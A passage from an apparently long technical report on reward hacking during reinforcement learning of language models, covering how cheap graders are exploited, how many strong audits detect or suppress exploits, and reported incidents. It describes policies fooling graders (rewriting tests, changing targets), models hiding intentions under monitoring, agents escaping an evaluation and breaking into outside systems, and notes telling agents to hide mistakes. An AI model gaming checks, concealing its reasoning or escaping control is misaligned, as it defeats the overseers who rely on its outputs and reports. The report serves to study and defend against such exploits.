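| Prompt updates, research plans (30 times fewer) | about 35% | 3,300 | $127 | $83,000 |
| Fine-tuning, stories (20 times fewer) | about 80% | 5,000 | $190 | $125,000 |
| Fine-tuning, research plans (10 times fewer) | 100% | 10,000 | $380 | $250,000 |
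| Fine-tuning, stories (3 times fewer) | 100% | 33,300 | $1,270 | $833,000 |

The savings may be smaller in a short run, because the first batch of grades stays the same size. The story policy produced 64 rollouts per step, so 100,000 rollouts take about 1,560 steps. The ultra-light setting would then need 3,000 grades at the start and 1,500 more at each of steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500, for a total of 7,500 instead of 5,000. The heavy setting would need 30,000, slightly fewer than in the table.

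Grading all 100,000 rollouts once with the weak grader, at the same length, costs another $38 at the open model's price of $0.04 and $0.20 per million tokens. With prompt updates, the story grader scored each rollout six times and averaged the results. Doing the same here would cost $228, three times the expert's $76. Prompt updates therefore make more sense when the expert is a person than a model, for which fine-tuning is better value, although the table leaves out the GPU time for training the student.

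For research plans, the expert could reason for up to 32,000 tokens before writing its report. If it wrote 10,000 tokens per grade, grading every rollout would cost $20,800, and a tenfold reduction in that cost would save about $18,700.

### A fast student for robot videos

*ROBOALIGN-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same loop to save time. Its policy generates videos predicting what happens when a robot carries out given actions. The strong judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on 10,000 annotated videos and takes about 2.8 seconds per video. It scores six qualities, such as whether the robot followed the instruction and whether objects moved plausibly, for a total of up to 10 points. The student has 98 million parameters, uses eight frames and returns the six scores in about 20 milliseconds.

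With 16 videos per training step, the judge would take about 45 seconds to grade each step, or 12 seconds with four copies running in parallel. The student takes about a third of a second. Over 1,000 steps, this reduces grading time from 3 to 12 hours down to about 5 minutes.

At regular intervals, the judge scores fresh videos from the policy and the student trains on those scores. Even a small amount of this rescoring takes up most of the grading time. If the judge rescored 1% of the videos, the average grading time per video would rise from 20 to 48 milliseconds. At 10%, it would be 300 milliseconds, and grading would be only about nine times as fast as using the judge alone, instead of 140 times.

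Policies trained with the refreshed student scored 8.52 out of 10, compared with 8.09 for a student distilled once. The scores came from the same judge that taught the student, so they may include exploits of that judge. A separate measure of how closely the videos resemble real ones improved only from 0.176 to 0.173 (lower is better). The evidence for refreshing is weaker here than in the restarted story runs. Like the student that failed at grading stories, this one learned only from scores. Scoring six separate qualities may give it more guidance than one overall mark, but neither study tested that.

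### When the policy supplies the grader's training data

In this loop, the policy's own outputs determine what the grader learns next. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can worsen the policy's exploitation of the grader. The policy moves toward outputs that the grader overrates, and by the time the trainer corrects the grader there, the policy has moved to others that the grader has not learned to score. If the grader forgets what it learned earlier as it fits the new data, the cycle can continue indefinitely.

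A small simulation demonstrated this. The policy chose ten numbers, and the true reward peaked at one combination. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 steps against the grader, and the grader then trained on the 50 most recent samples with their true rewards. The policy improved at first, then settled far from the best combination. Because the grader trained on exact rewards, errors by the strong judge could not have caused the failure.

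Enlarging the grader from 32 to 256 units in each of its two layers and keeping every past sample largely fixed the problem. Raising the number of stored samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but with the full history the policy came close to the best result. Keeping the strong judge's old grades is an easy precaution because they are already paid for. The simulation doesn't show how large a language-model grader has to be.

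The team also proposes a correction to the reward. In its simplest form, it uses the change in the grader's score for the same output after the latest update:

corrected reward = new score + γ × (new score − old score)

If an update lowers the grader's score for an answer from 7 to 5 and γ is 0.5, the policy receives 4. The correction assumes that the grader was overrating the answer and still is, by a smaller amount. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a model judged answers to 817 factual questions. It preferred the policy trained with a version of this correction 242 times and the ordinary policy 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that consulted the strong judge about every candidate answer won 440 to 256, but those extra grades would cancel the saving. The 242-to-201 advantage is small, and the test didn't show whether the ordinary run had collapsed as the simulation did.

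*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) views the same process more favorably, arguing that under certain mathematical conditions, a policy that maximizes its reward also produces the examples that are hardest for the current grader, which are useful for correcting it. The two arguments are compatible. Training on the policy's outputs concentrates the strong judge's effort on the grader's errors, but this helps only if the grader can learn the corrections without forgetting earlier ones. In Ye and Benton's runs, where the grader was as large as the policy, it mostly could.

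### When the strong judge goes out of date

Retraining brings the student closer to the strong judge, but it cannot correct the judge's own mistakes. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed grader stays effective as the policy becomes more capable. The team describes a three-way trade-off. Tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to fool but check only part of what the user wants. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to exploit. Human experts have good coverage and are hard to fool, but they cannot grade at scale.

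Its evidence comes from coding agents that repair software, with tests as the grader. The team had already deleted later changes from the software's history and cut off the internet for tasks that did not need it. The agent still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of training rollouts, and those rollouts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The team then added a judge that removes tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and a monitor that examines the agent's actions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the rate of passes by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the rate of honest passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both are shares of the same tasks, the total pass rate fell by about eight points even though the agent had improved.

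Retraining the student on the test results would not have fixed this, because the tests also accept copied solutions. Similarly, a student retrained on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts would learn to reward the invented rules that fooled that model.

The Qwen team's claim is still too broad. A program that checks decimal sums does not go out of date, and the coding result supports adding better checks at one point in development but doesn't show that every grader must eventually fail. For judges, the length of training seems to matter. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-OSS-120B ended at step 450, well before the policy in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments learned to fool the same model, though the policies and tasks differed.

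## How many strong checks a run needs

Retraining a weak grader can take thousands of new verdicts from the strong judge in every round. A trainer can instead leave the weak grader unchanged and have the strong judge recheck some of the rollouts that the weak grader accepted. A few hundred of these audits are often enough to warn the trainer that the policy has begun to exploit the weak grader. Correcting the rewards so that the policy no longer gains from the exploit usually requires auditing a large share of all accepted rollouts for as long as training lasts.

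### Noticing an exploit

If a share h of the accepted rollouts are exploits and the trainer audits n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − h)^n

If 1% of accepted rollouts contain exploits, auditing 300 of them gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table uses the strong judge's cost in the medical run, 23 cents per rollout.

| Share of accepted rollouts that are exploits | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost |
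|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $7 |
| 1% | 299 | $69 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $690 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $6,900 |

The number of strong checks a run needs is roughly three divided by the share of exploits to be detected, and it hardly depends on how long the run is. If 300 strong checks find no exploits, the share is probably below 1%. The medical run produced 30,720 rollouts in 120 steps, so 300 strong checks would have covered about 1% of them.

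The calculation assumes that the strong judge detects every exploit. If it detects half of them, the trainer needs twice as many audits. If it accepts them all, as GPT-OSS-120B did with the invented rules, more audits will not help.

Exploits also spread during training, so the timing of audits matters. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.1% of accepted rollouts and its share doubles every ten steps. Three audits per step have a 95% chance of catching it by about step 62, when it makes up 7% of accepted rollouts. Thirty audits per step reach the same chance by about step 31, when the exploit makes up less than 1%. Catching it about 30 steps earlier may be worth the money for ten times as many audits, because policies that have gone wrong are hard to repair.

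Most weak graders accept some bad rollouts before any exploit develops, so a single rejection by the strong judge is often weak evidence of an exploit. The trainer has to look for a rise in the rejection rate instead. Suppose that at the start of the run, the strong judge rejects 10% of the rollouts the weak grader accepts. With 200 audits then and 200 later, the trainer has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. The same chance of detecting a rise to 12% takes about 3,800 audits each time, which cost $870 per round.

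### Auditing more as evidence builds

A trainer can start with few audits and add more when the results look bad. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, designed a rule of this kind for companies that monitor a finished product. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a strong judge rescores a sample. For each combination of topic and grading criterion, the monitor keeps a running measure of evidence, W, which rises when the strong judge's scores fall below the expected level. The probability of sending the next answer to the strong judge is

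π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × W / T

Here π₀ is the minimum share of answers sent to the strong judge, and T is the evidence needed to trigger an alarm. With a minimum of 10%, the monitor sends 55% of answers to the strong judge when the evidence is halfway to T. Li sets T so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 10%, however often the team looks at the results. An ordinary significance test loses this protection if the team repeats it after every new score. In a related experiment, a test repeated this way raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

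The strong judge cost eight times as much per answer as the cheap one. Compared with using the strong judge on everything, the cost is therefore

0.125 + S / L

where S is the number of answers the strong judge scores and L is the total number. A trainer already pays for the weak grader, so audits add only S / L.

Li tested the monitor on simulated streams of answers in which quality fell on one topic and one criterion, a drop the cheap judge could not detect. The monitor detected it at 21% to 28% of the full cost. Sampling a constant 30% of answers cost 43% and still missed the drop in 28% of runs. However, the monitor was slower to raise the alarm, and when the drop was faint it did no better than sampling at a constant rate with the same budget.

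Keeping separate evidence for each topic mattered more. When Li pooled all the topics, the monitor never detected the milder drop, even with the strong judge scoring 30% of answers. Pooling can hide an exploit in the same way. If the rejection rate rises from 10% to 20% on a tenth of the prompts, the overall rate rises only to 11%. A trainer should count audit results separately for each kind of prompt.

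A strong judge rented from another company can also change during a run, which could look like a change in the policy. To tell these apart, Li has the current judge regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. In a test where a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge, the set had 200 answers, and the judge regraded one of them for every five new answers it graded. This detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another.

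Li's tests simulated a single drop in quality. In training, the policy changes at every step and moves toward whatever the weak grader overrates, so a rule that waits for evidence may respond only after the exploit has spread. The minimum rate of strong checks therefore probably needs to be higher in training than in those tests.

### When a small share of exploits grows

A few exploits at the start of training do not always take over, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when they do. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), automatic checks supply the reward. The paper assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, so every response is either correct, an accepted exploit or a rejected failure. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are exploits. The average reward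 is p regardless of q, but the share of all responses that are correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 45%, the average reward goes up by a third, but the share of correct responses falls from 48% to 44%.

In their analysis, training moves the policy's parameters smoothly in the direction that raises p fastest. For each group of responses, there is also a direction that raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Call these directions s_G for correct responses, s_H for exploits and s_N for rejected ones. The exploits' share of accepted responses grows exactly when

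(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also makes exploits more likely relative to correct responses. It can be positive or negative. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because exploits that are already common contribute more to the update, which can make them spread further.

In one of the team's simulations, the first term starts at −1 and the second at 4q, so the exploits' share grows at first only if it starts above 25%. When that share started at 10%, correct responses increased throughout the plotted training. At 30% they increased and then declined, and at 50% they declined from the beginning.

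In an even simpler case, with one prompt and a separate parameter for each of three possible answers, the exploit's share grows whenever the exploit is more common than the correct answer. This may help explain why Lyu and colleagues saw exploits only on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. But the threshold above which exploits grow depends on the policy's parameters and shifts during training, so no fixed share of exploits is safe in general.

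### Why the weak grader's record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that studying the training record alone cannot guarantee finding exploits, although it would be cheaper than running strong checks. The record includes the prompts, the responses, the weak grader's verdicts and the policy's own probabilities.

Suppose two training runs have the same setup and random choices, but every accepted response is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the policies receive the same updates and produce the same responses, so the records match exactly. An alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off in both runs or in neither.

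The same argument applies to identifying individual exploits and to reducing them. Suppose a change to training makes one group of accepted responses rarer and another more common. The change helps if the first group contains the exploits and does harm if it contains the correct responses, but the weak grader's record is the same in both cases. The gradient penalty that Ackermann and colleagues proposed uses only the weak grader's rewards, so it cannot distinguish these cases either. In their simulation with a small neural network, exploits became more common despite the penalty.

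The proof is consistent with the diagnostics that have worked in practice. It covers every division of accepted responses into right and wrong, including one that anyone who understands the task can rule out, in which "Thought process:" is the right answer to a mathematics problem. The agent that Wang and colleagues built to read training logs could draw on a language model's knowledge of what a reasonable answer looks like. The self-internalization gap depends on the assumption that answers written with the rubric in view are good, which Mahmoud and colleagues confirmed with their panel of strong judges.

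A trainer could likewise use a few hundred audits to test whether a cheap diagnostic works on the current task, then run the diagnostic on every rollout. The audits would have to continue at a low rate, because an assumption that holds early in the run may fail later.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes another source of extra information, the model's own reasoning. OpenAI's models often wrote out their plans there, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second language model that read the reasoning could flag the exploits. When OpenAI penalized the flagged thoughts during training, most of the misbehavior continued, but the model hid its intentions.

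That result is a reason to keep audits that affect the reward separate from audits that monitor training. Once a strong judge's verdicts affect the reward, training rewards the policy for fooling that judge, so the judge's later verdicts become weaker evidence that training is going well. The trainer therefore needs some checks that never enter the reward, ideally from a different judge or from people.

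### What OpenAI discloses about its training runs

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI was monitoring all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs by October 2026. Simple detectors look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read a full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. These checks resemble a cascade, but the reviewer models may not read every rollout, and a trainer who wanted to copy the practice would need to know what share they read.

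OpenAI tested the system by replaying an incident from earlier in 2026, in which agents escaped an evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. A known incident is an easy test, but in September the system also caught a new one, flagging within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the live internet.

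These monitors mainly look for dangerous actions, which are easier to define than a rollout that earns an undeserved reward. A closer case is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose agents wrote notes telling themselves to hide mistakes when they resumed a task. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected such notes in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during that model's training, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. The notes matter for grading because judges often rely on an agent's own account of its work, as Sun and colleagues found.

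By the arithmetic above, a trainer would need about 140 random checks to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at the higher rate, and about 1,100 at the lower one. Both rates include only behavior that a monitor detected, so the true rates may be higher.

Rarer behavior took longer to find. On July 18, one unreleased model put instructions to ignore its developers into 27 of its summaries, and OpenAI discovered them on August 9. OpenAI cautioned that such cases are individual examples and do not measure how often its models misbehave, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

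### How many audits make exploiting unprofitable

To correct the rewards, the trainer lowers the reward of each exploit that an audit catches. Suppose an uncaught exploit earns a, a caught one earns c, and an honest failure earns b. If the trainer audits accepted rollouts with probability p, an exploit earns on average

(1 − p) × a + p × c

This is less than b when

p > (a − b) / (a − c)

If a caught exploit earns the same as an honest failure (c = b), the trainer has to audit everything, because at any lower audit rate exploiting earns more on average than failing honestly. If caught exploits earn less than honest failures, the trainer needs fewer audits. The table uses a reward of 1 for an accepted rollout and 0 for an honest failure. Its audit costs for the medical run assume that the weak grader accepts half of the run's 30,720 rollouts.

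| Reward for a caught exploit | Share of accepted rollouts to audit | Number of audits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15,360 | $3,500 |
| −1 | 50% | 7,680 | $1,800 |
| −3 | 25% | 3,840 | $880 |
| −9 | 10% | 1,536 | $350 |

Even the cheapest of these costs five times as much as the 300 audits that would probably reveal an exploit with a 1% share.

Under GRPO, the audit rate can be lower when some honest attempts succeed, because they raise the group's average. If a share s of the group's other rollouts, leaving out the exploits, are correct, an exploit's average centered advantage is negative when

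p > (1 − s) × (a − b) / (a − c)

In a group with two correct rollouts, four honest failures and two exploits, two of the six honest rollouts are correct, so s is 1/3. With a reward of −1 for caught exploits, the required rate then falls from 50% to 33%. Hard prompts need the most auditing, because on prompts that the policy never solves honestly, s is zero and the required rate stays at 50%.

Experiments by Li and colleagues are consistent with this calculation. An accepted rollout earns 1.2 in their arithmetic environment and 3.5 in their programming environment, and a well-formed failure earns 0.2 and 0.5. A caught exploit earns −0.8 and −2.5, which is as far below the failure reward as the accepted reward is above it, so the required rate is 50% before any allowance for correct rollouts. They audited only 28% and 33% of accepted rollouts.

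In the programming runs with random audits at the 33% budget, exploits rose from about 24% of rollouts at the start to between 36% and 56% by the end. Random audits of whole groups also failed the one time the team tried them in the arithmetic environment. The formula is only approximate for these runs because their GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Random audits would reach the required rate at those budgets only if the reward for a caught exploit fell to about −2.4 and −5.6, respectively. However, GRPO limits the effect of penalties that size, and choosing which groups to audit suppressed the exploits without large penalties.

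If the strong judge catches only 70% of the exploits it reads, the trainer has to divide the required audit rate by 0.7, which raises it from 50% to 71%. The judge will also wrongly reject some correct rollouts. If it rejects 5% of the correct ones it reads, then at the required audit rate, correct rollouts lose an average of 5% of the difference between a and b, whatever the penalty. With a larger penalty, fewer correct rollouts are penalized, but each loses more, which makes training noisier.

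### Fines, inspectors and the price of information

Economists have used this reasoning since 1968, when Gary Becker argued that a rational offender compares the gain from breaking a rule with the chance of punishment and its severity. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the idea to a model that solves tasks (the solver) and a second model that decides whether to inspect the solution (the auditor). The solver stops gaining from misbehavior when the probability of an audit exceeds

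Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Here Ω is the extra benefit of misbehaving, r_A is the reward for good behavior, and r_M is the training reward when an audit catches misbehavior. If honest failure earns r_A, an uncaught exploit earns r_A + Ω, and a caught one earns r_M + Ω, then this formula is the same as (a − b) / (a − c).

Their auditor has costs and rewards of its own. Suppose it earns 1 for catching misbehavior, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses a further 0.5 for a false accusation. Auditing is then worthwhile only while the solver misbehaves more than 40% of the time. Heavier fines make the solver behave, so the auditor stops auditing and the solver gains from misbehaving again. The model has an equilibrium, but it is unstable. At that point, doubling r_A − r_M would halve the rate of auditing but would not change how often the solver misbehaves, which depends only on the auditor's rewards.

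A trainer who sets the audit budget by the number of exploits found last week has the same problem as this auditor. Fixing the audit rate before the run avoids it, because the policy cannot then lower the rate by temporarily producing fewer exploits.

Agarwal and colleagues instead adjusted the rewards during training. In a programming task, a 7-billion-parameter solver could answer or decline, and an auditor tried to write a test that the solution would fail. The share of samples with a wrong solution fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with adjusted rewards and stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. On an outside benchmark, the solver trained with adjusted rewards gave wrong solutions on 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for one trained with simple pass-or-fail rewards, but it also solved fewer problems because it declined more often. The team trained each version once and did not try to find the best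 audit rate.

Because audits cost money, it also matters when to stop buying them. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that sees its reward only if it pays a fee. In the simplest version, the learner repeatedly chooses among a few options whose average rewards never change. The best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. Once the learner declines to pay, it enters the next round with the same knowledge and less time to use anything new, so the information can't be worth more than it was before.

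When a learner must pay to see rewards, its worst-case loss relative to always choosing the best option grows with n^(2/3) over n rounds, rather than n^(1/2) when rewards are free. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a loss of 10,000 rather than 1,000.

Krueger and colleagues also explain why a learner that values each observation separately stops buying them too early. A single observation rarely changes which option looks best, so it seems worthless. Their rule estimates how many observations would be needed to change the decision, and buys only if together they cost less than the expected loss from deciding now. A trainer can similarly budget for a batch of audits large enough to change a decision, such as whether to stop the run. The audits are useless as a warning if the trainer would continue whatever they found.

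The advice to stop buying strong checks does not carry over to training, because it assumes that each option's reward stays the same, while a policy keeps changing. If exploits disappeared because the checks made them unrewarding, they can return once the checks end.

### Correcting the update

Audits can also change the training update directly. Moya and colleagues use them to estimate the direction in the policy's parameters that raises the probability of exploits fastest, h, and then push the other way. Subtracting h alone could also make correct responses less likely, because the same parameters produce both. Their projected correction first removes the part of h that points along g, the direction that raises acceptance fastest:

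h⊥ = h − (g · h / g · g) × g

update = g − λ × h⊥

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the policy has two parameters, g is (1, 0) and h is (0.5, 1). Ordinary training raises acceptance at a rate of 1, half from correct responses and half from exploits. The projected direction h⊥ is (0, 1), so with λ at 1 the update is (1, −1). Acceptance still rises at a rate of 1, but exploits fall at a rate of 0.5 and correct responses rise at a rate of 1.5. Subtracting h without the projection would have cut the growth in acceptance to 0.5.

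Under several assumptions, the team proves that this correction limits the exploits' share of accepted responses:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + D / (4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier's rewards favor exploits over correct responses, and κ measures how effective the correction is. As the influence of the starting share of exploits fades, the upper limit on their share approaches D / (4λκ). If D is 0.4 and λκ is 2, exploits are limited to about 5%.

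The proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response and stays fixed during training, that the audits make no mistakes and cover every exploit the policy might produce, and that the correction stays strong enough throughout. It also assumes exact, continuous updates, which real training only approximates. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, total correctness can fall even while exploits become rarer.

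The team tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each with a pair of digits, giving a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt also included a hint whose last two digits were correct and whose other digits were wrong, so a policy that copied the hint passed the check with a wrong answer.

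The team first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran reinforcement learning for 20 rounds with 16 responses each. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

| Training method | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
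| GRPO with projected correction | 100% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 50% | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 25% | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | 25% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Ordinary training almost eliminated correct answers while the verifier accepted nearly everything. With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of accepted responses gave nearly the same result as auditing all of them, and took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 292.6.

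The projection made less difference. The simpler, unprojected correction ended slightly ahead in every comparison, but the projected one learned faster. With full auditing, 85.0% of the projected version's answers on a separate set of prompts were correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the unprojected version.

Auditing a quarter of responses is well below the 50% that random audits need when the penalty is the same size as the reward. The correction can work at this rate because it gives each audited exploit four times the weight. The corrective step is also at least as long as the ordinary training step, so fewer audits do not weaken it, though they do make its direction less certain. In separate simulations that audited the same fixed set of responses throughout, low coverage left many more exploits.

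The toy task was also unusually favorable. It had one obvious exploit, the audits were always right, and about 56% of accepted responses were exploits at the start. If only 1% had been exploits, 72 audits would have found fewer than one on average, and the correction would have had almost no detected exploits to use.

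## Which rollouts to check and what a caught exploit should earn

Random audits failed in the programming runs when the budget covered one third of the accepted rollouts. Li and colleagues used the same environment, budget and penalty but first audited prompts on which few rollouts had passed, and the exploits almost disappeared. They treat an audit as two separate decisions, which rollouts to check and what reward to give an exploit that the strong check catches, and a poor choice on either could ruin a run.

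### Two environments with a loophole

Testing an audit method requires a weak check that the policy can fool and an exact strong check, so that researchers can label every rollout and count the exploits. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides both in an arithmetic environment. The policy gets a solution file, which states some numbers and a target, and a test file that checks the solution. The weak check runs the test file. The strong check compares the policy's expression with the original numbers and target, which takes almost no compute. If the numbers are 4, 6 and 9 and the target is 33, an honest solution is 4 × 6 + 9. The policy can exploit the weak check by writing 4 + 6 + 9 and changing the target to 19. Of eight models that Khalifa's team trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the test. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually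 did so on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target.

Aria Wong built the programming environment for *Steering RL Training* (2025) from LeetCode coding problems. The policy can replace the real tests by defining its own run_tests function, but the strong check runs the real ones. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried this in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it exploited it on about 79% of evaluation problems. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but still wrote its own test function.

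Li and colleagues started from checkpoints where about a quarter of rollouts were already exploits, then trained for 40 more steps of 256 rollouts each.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Prompts × rollouts per step | 16 × 16 | 32 × 8 |
| Exploits at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Reward for an accepted rollout | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward for a well-formed failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
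| Reward for a caught exploit | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Share of accepted rollouts audited | 33% | 28% |

### Checking the groups with few passes first

Suppose the weak check accepts k of the K rollouts in a group and the rest earn the failure reward. In the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, each accepted rollout gets an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

The two rewards cancel out of the formula. The table applies it to a group of 16.

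| Accepted rollouts in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.25 |

An uncaught exploit pushes the policy 15 times as hard when it is the only pass in its group of 16 rollouts as when 15 of them pass. Fifteen checks can therefore remove a total advantage of 56 if they are spread over 15 groups with one exploit each, but only 3.75 if they all go to one group with 15 exploits. An accepted rollout is also more likely to be an exploit when few others in its group pass, because the prompt is probably hard. In the first five LeetCode steps, 55% to 63% of checks caught an exploit when the team checked the groups with the fewest passes first, compared with 44% to 46% when it picked groups at random.

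Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The weak check grades every rollout, and the trainer counts the passes in each group.
2. The trainer sets the number of strong checks as a fixed share of the accepted rollouts.
3. The trainer sorts the groups by number of passes and audits every accepted rollout in each group, starting with the fewest passes.
4. When the next group has more passes than there are checks left, the trainer audits it with a probability equal to the checks left divided by its passes.
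5. Each caught exploit gets the penalty, and GRPO computes the advantages as usual.

Suppose the 16 groups have 0, 1, 2, ..., 15 passes. That makes 120 accepted rollouts, and checking a third of them gives a budget of 40 checks. The groups with one to eight passes use 36 checks. The group with nine passes is audited with probability 4/9, which uses the remaining four on average. The six groups with more passes hold 75 of the 120 accepted rollouts and get no checks.

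Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves the smallest total advantage on exploits, among methods that pick whole groups by their number of passes and give every caught exploit the same reward. The proof assumes that a check is worth no more in a group with many passes than in one with few. They tested the order on 72 sets of recorded rollouts, scoring each set in two ways. It was the best of these methods in 123 of the 144 cases and very close to the best in the rest.

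Selecting which rollouts to use did not help Ye and Benton when they rewrote a grader's prompt. But they used the selected rollouts only as examples, whereas each audit here changes a reward that the policy trains on.

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman recommend the opposite order in an October 2026 blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*. According to Li and colleagues, the post recommends more checks for groups with more passes. But its aim was to estimate the result of a full audit of a fixed set of coding sessions as precisely as possible, and its comparison did not involve training a policy.

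### What a caught exploit should earn

When the strong check rejects a rollout, the obvious choice is to give it the same reward as an honest failure. The table shows the effect on a LeetCode group with four exploits and twelve failures if the trainer audits all four exploits.

| Reward for each exploit | Advantage of an exploit | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
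| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With the failure reward, all 16 rollouts earn 0.5 and the group drops out of the update. The audit has cancelled the push toward these four exploits, but those in the groups that nobody audited still get positive advantages, so the policy keeps moving toward exploits overall. The penalty turns the push around, so the audited groups can offset the others. Li and colleagues set it at

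2b − a

where a is the reward for an accepted rollout and b the reward for a failure. Because this "reflected" penalty is as far below b as a is above it, it exactly reverses all the advantages in a group where every accepted rollout is an exploit.

If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty hardly matters in such a group. Any reward below 0.5 gives the caught exploits the same advantage of −1.68, and a LeetCode run with a penalty of −0.25 also removed the exploits. The size matters more when the group also contains correct answers. With two correct answers, two exploits and twelve failures, giving the caught exploits 0.5 leaves them an advantage of −0.37, because the correct answers raise the group's average. A penalty of −2.5 lowers that advantage to −1.94.

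This may explain why milder penalties worked for Khalifa and colleagues. They gave correct solutions 1, failures 0 and caught exploits 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, so an exploit always earned more than an honest failure. They caught every exploit, and all three settings brought the exploit rate below 20%, with larger penalties lowering it further. A reward of 0.25 gives exploits a negative advantage once more than a quarter of the group's honest rollouts are correct. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model that could often solve the arithmetic. On prompts it could not solve, training with the same penalty would still have favored the exploit.

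### What the runs showed

The LeetCode results below show the share of rollouts that were exploits in the last ten of the 40 steps. Ranges cover three runs, and single figures come from one run, except for the 0% in the last row, which all three runs reached.

| Accepted rollouts audited | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits at the end | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none caught | 53.4% | 0 |
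| A third, in random groups | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| A third, picked singly at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 |
| A third, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Eight random groups per step | 0.5 | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| Eight groups with fewest passes per step | 0.5 | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| Eight groups with fewest passes per step | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |
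| All | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% | all |
| All | −2.5 | 0% | all |

Low-pass selection removed the exploits within about ten steps, using about half as many checks as the random methods with the same budget rule. The budget is a share of the accepted rollouts, so the number of checks falls as exploits disappear. With the failure reward, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes did no better than auditing eight random ones.

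Even a full audit was unreliable with the failure reward. One reason is that an answer can define its own test function and still pass the real tests. The strong check accepts such an answer, so it earns the full reward, and training keeps reinforcing the habit that produces exploits. After full audits with the failure reward, 1.8% to 43% of late rollouts still contained a home-made test function, compared with at most 0.12% with the penalty.

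Removing the exploits did not make the policy better at programming. On 119 held-out LeetCode problems, policies trained with low-pass audits and those trained with random group audits differed in accuracy by at most 1.5 points in each of three pairs of runs. On held-out problems, the policies trained with random group audits exploited the grader in 49% to 62% of answers, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for those trained with low-pass audits. In the one comparison of this kind in Countdown-Code, however, low-pass selection raised accuracy on held-out problems by 5.3 points.

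### How small the budget can be

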